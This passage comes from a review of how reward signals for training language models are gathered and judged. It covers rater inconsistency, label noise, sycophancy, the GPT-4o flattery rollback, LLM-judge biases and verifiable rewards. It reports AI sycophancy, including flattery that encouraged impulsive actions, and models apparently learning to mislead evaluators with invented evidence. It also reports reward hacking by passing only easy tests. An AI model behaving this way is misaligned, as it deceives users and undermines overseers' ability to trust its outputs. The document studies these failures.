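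Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater may have had a good reason to score the replies differently. Of the 65 pairs with identical prompts and replies, 44 also came from the same chatbot, and these are the cases in the table.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons (36%), a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points. The 673 comparisons cover only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers expected one prompt to seem more harmful. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave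 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should be rated higher, and even the equivalence judgments are debatable. In one supposedly equivalent pair, the first prompt is a question about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app "without exploiting" its weaknesses, and the second is a request for detailed steps. A rater could reasonably find the second more worrying.

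### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

Rater inconsistency matters more when it favors one verdict. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues mistakenly present the full 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings after filtering out inconsistent raters.

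They also report that filtering changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Some of these changes may have little to do with consistency, because any small group can change the result of a close vote and the simulation did not include random halves for comparison.

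The measure of consistency is questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. By this measure, a rater who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 90 looks more consistent than one who gives a mild prompt 20 and a graphic one 95, although the second rater may simply be paying closer attention. So the 13-point gap could partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request on its details.

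The study makes a good case that some labels do not reflect a stable preference, but it does not establish how many. It also found no easy way to screen for inconsistent raters, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Estimates of label noise

Another way to look for bad labels is to check whether they fit the rest of the dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did this for five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags any that look implausible.

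| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue comparisons) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 47.8% |

These percentages are sometimes poor estimates of how many labels are wrong. If 39% of Anthropic's labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them. Yet Lee and colleagues' reward model matched 76% of the human choices in the helpful part of that data. Either many flagged labels are correct, or the errors follow patterns that a model can learn. For SHP, a figure near 50% could simply mean that Cleanlab's model could hardly predict the labels.

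The low figures, by contrast, can miss mistakes that nearly every rater makes, because such mistakes are easy to predict and the software is unlikely to flag them. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback may look cleaner than Anthropic's human ones because a single model is more consistent than a crowd of people, whether or not its labels are right. To find errors that raters share, researchers need an independent way to tell which answer is better.

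### Confidence and agreement

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether overall ratings reflect factual accuracy. They collected 900 texts, mostly written by language models, that summarized news, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and unnecessary refusals.

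The researchers then fitted a statistical model to see how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source, which take more work to detect than refusals, also lowered ratings, but much less.

A bad overall impression also seems to have affected how the people checking for errors judged details. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply to a different prompt, and they correctly scored it below the proper reply more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in these misplaced replies, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt.

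In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their verdicts with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

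Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, possibly in part because better answers deserve more confidence. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, also sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but it differed from them in many ways besides RLHF. The evidence that confidence misleads raters is considerably stronger than the evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 overconfident.

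Raters also favor replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of task and found that all five were sycophantic, meaning they told users what the users wanted to hear. For example, an assistant might praise an argument because the user wrote it, or abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers then examined about 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views.

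They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply endorsing a user's misconception to a correct one. However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the sycophantic replies in that test came from a model explicitly told to deceive people. The test shows that raters can be misled by persuasive sycophancy, but not that ordinary training produces it.

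### Convincing without being right

Wen and colleagues trained models with ordinary RLHF and measured whether people became worse at spotting the models' mistakes. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, which the evaluators did not see. For the questions, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

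The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. In the table, "wrong outputs accepted" covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
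|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up judging 58.5% of answers incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. They used their full three minutes, so lack of effort does not explain the decline. The trained model made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence, while the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

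These results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three setups, repeated the experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They have not rerun the other two.

The programming result is also limited because the policy never trained on human preferences for programs. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, and it did correlate with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators). But learning to pass two easy tests without solving the problem is reward hacking, which might not happen with a reward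 model trained on people's judgments.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Raters cannot penalize a mistake they don't see, so a policy can earn the same reward by hiding mistakes as by avoiding them. But the evidence that standard RLHF leads models to mislead people as much as Wen and colleagues reported is now weak.

Before any reinforcement learning, the study's experienced evaluators, who had a few minutes per item, already misjudged 31% of the programs and more than 40% of the answers. These error rates do not depend on the disputed training.

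### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

The best-known failure of human feedback was the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

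In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combined several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real problem, but users can also favor replies that agree with them.

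The new reward could change the policy's behavior even if it counted for less than the main rewards. Suppose the main rewards give an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts for a quarter as much as the main rewards, the honest reply still scores higher, 1.10 to 1.03. If it counts for half as much, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.25 to 1.20, and training will push the policy toward flattery.

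OpenAI described something similar. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings, added fresher data, and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published no test with the thumbs reward removed, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

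OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

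After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even if user tests looked good.

### Who supplies the labels

By 2026, OpenAI was also using paid reviewers to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real users' conversations. Each contractor first summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. The instructions ask for replies that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The contractors' work also includes discouraging sycophancy and replies in which ChatGPT describes itself as if it were human. Unlike users who click thumbs-up, the contractors have a definite standard to apply and judge flattery aimed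 at someone else. OpenAI has not shown how much this improves the labels.

A week later, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor said this happened "all the time" and that many people had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

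The contractors write critiques as well as giving ratings, and these accounts do not show how many preference labels came from AI. AI use is also hard to detect. One internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A contractor who only clicks on the better of two replies leaves far fewer clues.

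A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst reply. If 80% of honest raters prefer reply A and a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that tenth instead deliberately pick the reply they think is worse, A's share falls to 74%, but A still wins.

Undisclosed AI labels could do more harm because they may share the same biases. If many contractors consult the same chatbot, its biases will look like agreement among independent people. The developer would pay human prices for AI labels without being able to choose the model, write its instructions or correct its known biases. Experiments comparing human and AI labels would also become harder to interpret.

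### What developers can do with imperfect labels

An unstable choice can still be informative. If someone would choose reply A in 75% of the situations in which they might see the pair, they have a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent it as a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect real considerations. They object that the same 75% could come from the order of the replies or from incidental wording, neither of which a reward model should learn.

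Discarding unsure or inconsistent judgments did not help in the earlier summary and translation studies. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would produce better reward models.

Pan and colleagues found some evidence for filtering. Their method lets the reward model ignore a fixed share of the labels, those that conflict most with labels on similar texts, and it outperformed other ways of handling noise. But they tested it mainly by reversing labels at chosen rates and treating the original labels as correct. Artificial errors like these may be easier to find than a bias that many raters share. Such a filter may also discard a minority's honest choices, because those conflict with the majority's labels too.

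When people's values differ, developers can try to represent the disagreement by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of an average. Suppose everyone gives one reply a score of 0.5, while half of people give another 1.5 and the rest give it −0.5. Both replies average 0.5, but people disagree about the second, and a cautious developer could train on the lower end of its range. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, predicted such ranges using Anthropic's data, which mixes choices of the more helpful reply with choices of the less harmful one. Their method detected the conflict between the two goals, and using the predicted ranges made the reward model less likely to favor replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

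Another option is to train a separate reward for each group or person. This can help only if their preferences differ and are reasonably stable. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of labelers outside its training data nearly as well as those of labelers in it. But OpenAI had screened and instructed the labelers, so this result is weak evidence of how much the public's preferences would differ.

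Some apparent differences in raters' values may come from unclear instructions. If a company asks for the more "helpful" reply, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Asking them the same question again would not reveal this problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend more specific criteria with examples, and separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

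Fairly good evidence supports better training and clearer instructions for labelers. In OpenAI's summary study, trained labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In the GPT-4o case, some expert testers noticed a problem that ordinary users' approval had concealed. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions and knowledgeable raters to reduce the influence of first impressions, but not remove it. Expertise has limits when time is short, as the error rates of Wen and colleagues' evaluators show.

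Developers can cheaply measure how often raters change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. The repeats would expose raters who click at random, but would miss a rater who always picks the more confident reply, because that rater's answers would be consistent.

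## 2023 to 2026: how reliable language models are as judges

Human raters sometimes rush or click at random, so replacing them with an LLM judge removes some of the noise in the labels. But LLM judges also make errors, and because one judge may label a whole dataset, it can repeat the same error thousands of times.

Researchers test judges by comparing their verdicts with people's or with answers known to be right, and by checking whether a verdict changes when something irrelevant does, such as the order of two answers. None of these tests is enough alone. A judge may agree with people because it shares their biases, known answers exist mainly for subjects like mathematics and programming, and a judge that always picks the longer answer will pass any test that only swaps the answers' order.

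### Agreement with people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions covering areas such as writing, roleplay and mathematics, and had six chatbots answer them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

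These figures leave out ties. The researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed after they swapped the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes those cases. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Leaving out ties particularly helps weak judges. Zheng and colleagues also compared three judges with about 3,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena:

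| Judge | Agreement with users, ties included | Ties excluded | Share of comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude (first version) | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Without ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude look almost as good as GPT-4, but only about half of their comparisons remain.

Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. Son, Ko and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, 2024) tested GPT-4o on Korean questions by pairing answers that people had scored above 3 out of 5 with answers scored 2 or lower. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 88% of these pairs. When it scored answers one at a time, its scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's. Rollouts for the same prompt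 come from the same policy and are often similar, so a judge used in training will have to compare many closely matched answers, which is harder.

People may also be wrong when they disagree with a model judge. Zheng and colleagues showed some of their raters GPT-4's explanation after a disagreement. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have missed something that the explanation pointed out, or the explanation may just have been persuasive.

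### Agreement with known answers

Questions with known answers avoid this ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The answers misled it even on basic problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The best method, which reduced the failures to 3, was to have GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers, then include its solution in the judging prompt as a reference.

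*JudgeBench* (2024) applies the same idea on a larger scale, using pairs with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer. A GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% across the four subject areas. The same model had reached 88% on Son and colleagues' pairs, so a high score on one set of comparisons may not carry over to another.

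GPT-4o is now an old model, so its 57% doesn't show what current judges can do. Newer judges are also harder to test on open-ended work, because the people qualified to check them are expensive and hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on business decisions, relied on experts for its main results. The paper points out that once the researchers lose access to those experts, adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study. The researchers also tried one frontier model as a judge, and it behaved as one would expect from earlier studies of LLM judges.

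Some tests of judges now use a language model for part of the scoring. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three commercial judges, mostly on their ability to tell whether a source supports a text. For some results, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right passage, and no person audited any of the scoring. The researchers therefore give more weight to results that do not depend on this model.

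Language models, like people, are weak at judging facts. When Son and colleagues had people insert false information or misrepresentations of Korean culture into answers, the model judges often failed to lower their scores. How well a model judged Korean answers depended more on how well it judged English ones than on how well it did on Korean-language tests.

### The order of the answers

To measure the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues generated two answers to each MT-Bench question with GPT-3.5 and had each judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude in 24%. Claude picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, partly because it favored the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude was consistent in 56% of cases.

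This test is hard because two answers from the same model may be equally good, which would make any choice between them arbitrary. Arbitrary choices should still favor each position about equally often, but GPT-4 favored the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in only 5%.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. For a large dataset, randomizing the order of each pair takes less compute and cancels the bias on average. Lee and colleagues instead average over both orders, so a contradiction becomes a label near 0.5 and the pair stays in the training data.

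Worked examples in the prompt can help too. Adding three raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, at four times the cost per prompt. Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Lee and colleagues later found that adding eight examples made their judge agree less with people.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove randomness from sampling. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reversed 8% of its verdicts when it sampled them from its own probabilities. Those probabilities showed real uncertainty about which answer was better for 43% of the pairs. Using the probabilities directly as soft labels avoids the sampling noise and preserves the uncertainty.

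### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with answers that were longer but no better. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version of 21 answers, and GPT-4 preferred it for 2. The test only detects a bias toward crude padding, so a judge that passes might still overrate an answer with a few unnecessary details.

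A common correction for length bias estimates how strongly a judge's verdicts depend on length and subtracts that effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that this made the judge better on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, where length was unrelated to quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people had given longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79), so the correction also removed real information about quality and made the judge worse.

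The correction also slightly lowered accuracy on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The judge identified 58% of the top two answers before the correction and 52% after it. But Nectar's rankings came from GPT-4, which also tends to reward detail, so the lower score may only mean that the corrected judge no longer favored detail as GPT-4 did.

To tell whether a judge favors long answers because they are long or because they are better, researchers have to compare its verdicts with human labels for the same kind of text. Even then, people may prefer longer texts partly because they contain more information, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

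### Preference for its own writing

Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may be better than the others, so researchers have to compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with an independent measure of quality. Zheng and colleagues used human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The judges also favored some other models, and the researchers considered the data too limited to establish self-preference.

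Later work found more evidence of self-preference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, treat it as a known bias, citing a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues among others. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

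Judges' preference for text from models like themselves varies in strength. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained language models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or model family.

The effect of self-preference on training depends on which texts the judge compares. If all the rollouts come from one policy and the judge gives each the same unearned bonus, the bonus cancels out. If the bonus is larger for texts that resemble the judge's own writing, training will push the policy toward that style. Self-preference also distorts labels when the judge compares an answer from its own model with one written by a person. One precaution is to use a judge from a different model family, but this doesn't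 address the biases that most models share.

A policy in training can find outputs that a judge overrates, so even an error that seldom appears in these tests can matter.

### Judges against specialized models

Besides using LLMs as judges, researchers developed successors to BLEU and ROUGE by training smaller models on human ratings to score one particular kind of text. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that people who build reward models have largely ignored this work, although both groups try to predict human judgments of text. In Gehrmann's analysis, fewer than 10% of citations were between the two fields.

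Gehrmann ran one experiment on RewardBench-M, a benchmark that includes pairs of translations, where the task is to pick the one people rated higher. Its creators had found that language models did well on easy pairs but poorly on hard ones, and concluded that judging the hard pairs might need more sophisticated methods. They had not tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard pairs. The table shows how often CometKiwi and the two best language models chose correctly.

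| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi, an older metric, was the best judge of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for translations into German, but the worst for both kinds of translation into English. Its average over the four rows is 68%, compared with about 72% for each of the language models. It still came close to a model nearly 60 times its size, and anyone training a model to translate from English into Chinese would have had good reason to choose it.

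In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The 7,793 summaries, in several languages, came from SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments, and the models received the same instructions as the human raters. All the models, including the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than a dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE data.

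This comparison somewhat favors the metric, because it was trained on the same collection and may have learned the raters' habits, including their mistakes. Gehrmann mentions such quirks in the labels as a possible explanation. Another 2025 study, by Huang and colleagues, found that LLM judges could outperform dedicated metrics in a similar setting, and Gehrmann concludes that it remains unclear whether judges have caught up on this task. The language models did outperform a strong general-purpose model for checking whether one text follows from another, so they could still be useful where no labeled training data exists.

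More recent work also supports using specialized models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three small reward models on human ratings of 1,920 comments on short stories. The models score whether a comment addresses the story's main problem, is specific to the story and would improve it. In a later human evaluation, their scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a group of LLM judges. The advantage is small, but the reward models also take much less compute to run on every rollout.

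Developers can also train a language model to judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such judges are often preferred to prompted frontier models because they perform better at smaller sizes and are more resistant to the common biases. As the title suggests, a judge trained on the answers of today's models may do worse on those of later ones.

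Gehrmann notes that reward-model benchmarks often poorly predict how well a trained policy will perform. Most of them count how often the reward model picks the best answer and ignore whether its score differences are the right size, which matters in training. One study that Gehrmann cites found that a reward model's performance in its weaker areas predicted policy performance better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area.

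### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

In the summary experiment, the two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while SEAHORSE's human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both models did worse than the dedicated metric, however, so their higher agreement does not necessarily mean they were more accurate than people.

Agreement implies accuracy only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If two equally accurate judges did so on yes-or-no questions, 89% agreement would mean that each is right about 94% of the time. But two copies of a model that is right 60% of the time could agree on every question. Without independence, 89% agreement shows only that at least one judge is wrong on the other 11% of questions, so their average accuracy is at most 94.5% and could be far lower.

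Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text and often from one another's outputs. Gehrmann suspects that the two reasoning models relied on similar features of the summaries. In the Chatbot Arena data, model judges also agreed with one another more often than with users. With ties excluded, each pair of judges among GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed 94% to 96% of the time, but they agreed with users only 83% to 87% of the time.

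Shared errors also limit the benefit of a panel of judges. A majority vote of three judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they all made the same mistakes. Son and colleagues pooled the verdicts of several large models and found only a slight improvement, and the panels still did worse than GPT-4o alone. They measured the overlap between judges with the variance inflation factor, which rises as each judge's scores become easier to predict from the others'. It rose from 10 to 17 as they added judges, which means the share of variation in a judge's scores that the others could account for rose from 90% to 94%.

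### Correcting a judge with human labels

An AI label is a cheap but biased stand-in for a human one. As in the earlier example of a judge that favored longer answers, developers can estimate the bias from a small sample with both kinds of label and subtract it:

corrected average = judge's average on many outputs + average of (human label − AI label) on the shared sample

The result is right on average however biased the judge is. Its uncertainty comes mostly from the second term, because the shared sample is small. A few human labels are enough to measure the judge's average error if its errors vary little from one output to the next, but if the judge is often wrong in both directions, this can take as many labels as measuring the model's quality directly.

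*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the share of a model's answers that are good by correcting for how often the judge rejects good answers and approves bad ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it approves 72% of a model's answers. The share of good answers is then (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. This works only if the error rates stay the same for each new model. Suppose 70% of a new model's answers are also good, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge approves 50% of them. The judge will then approve 78% of the model's answers, and the formula will overestimate the share of good ones at 80%.

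Without correction, even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues proved that this happens when an older model's answers to yes-or-no questions are used as the answer key and the newer models are right wherever the older one is right. Suppose the older model gets 80 of 100 questions right, model A gets those and 5 more, and model B gets those and 15 more. On the 20 questions that the older model got wrong, a newer model is marked correct only if it repeats the mistake. Model A repeats 15 mistakes and scores 95, while model B repeats only 5 and scores 85, even though it is more accurate.

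Real models overlap less neatly, but the problem remains. Dorner and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to supply the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Although the model answers 79% of the questions correctly, using its answers badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. In general, a judge that is right 85% of the time could overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. If nothing else is known about its errors, only models more than 30 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly.

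### How few human labels a judge saves

Dorner and colleagues then asked how many human labels a corrected judge can save. They measured this by how many human labels alone would give an equally precise estimate, and found that even unlimited AI labels multiply the value of a human sample by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If a judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed two and the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

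A judge can agree with people on most answers and still save few human labels, because it can be right about the many good answers but bad at finding the few bad ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a judge that rejects 50 of the good answers and approves 50 of the bad ones is right 90% of the time, but ρ² is about 0.20 and the factor is 1.25. A judge that catches all 100 bad answers but rejects 100 good ones is also right 90% of the time, and its factor is 1.8. A judge that approves 90% of answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time and saves no human labels.

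In practice the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench using expert votes as the ground truth. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

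The limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the factor to four. Tasks that are much easier to check than to do are therefore exceptions, as are tasks with enough data to train a specialized judge. Choosing more carefully which examples humans label might also help a little. The same limit applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

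These results are about estimating a model's average score, but training depends on the differences between rewards for outputs to the same prompt. Subtracting the judge's average error from every reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. To improve training, a correction has to change the scores of some outputs relative to others, for example by lowering the scores of long answers or confident mistakes. That requires human labels for each kind of error, including kinds that appear only after the policy starts to change.

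## 2024 to 2026: rewards from checkable answers and reference texts

For mathematics and programming, developers can use verifiable rewards, which a program can compute. This is cheaper than correcting an LLM judge with human labels. Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method popular.

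Gupta and Joshi (2026), who surveyed 58 studies of verifiable rewards and their errors in *Checking the Checkers*, say DeepSeek used rules instead of a learned reward model because rules are harder to exploit. A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, but a rule that checks whether an answer equals 77 works the same way throughout training. One earlier survey was too optimistic in presenting verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

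### What a program can check

To check a math answer, a program finds the final answer in the text, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. To check code, it runs the code on a set of tests. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also count format rules among these rewards. A format rule might require the final answer to appear in a box so that the program can find it. For formal proofs, the policy writes in a language such as Lean, and Lean's kernel checks whether every step follows.

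Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human influence remains in the answer or tests attached to each task. A rule-based reward needs a reference answer or tests for every new question, whereas a reward model can score answers to new prompts without them.

Many requests have no answer key. Tasks that automated metrics could easily score made up only about 18% of what InstructGPT's customers wanted. Even in mathematics, researchers often adapt the questions to suit the checker. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) describes OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Answers to its computational problems must be real numbers or intervals, which excludes variables, complex numbers and text. If a problem has several solutions, the required answer is something like their sum.

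### Right answers that the checker rejects

Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists common causes. Some checkers read only the first value, so they reject a response that gives 50, then 100, then the correct 150. A checker may also reject "The answer is C" when the reference is "C)1000".

Gupta and Joshi report that when these checkers accepted a math answer, it was right at least 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% in general science. These percentages come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which also reports that one checker accepted only 47% of the right answers in WebInstruct-Verified, a broader set of questions, and attributes this to the dataset's variety. All of these questions already had a reference answer, so the figures do not measure what share of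 all questions a rule could check.

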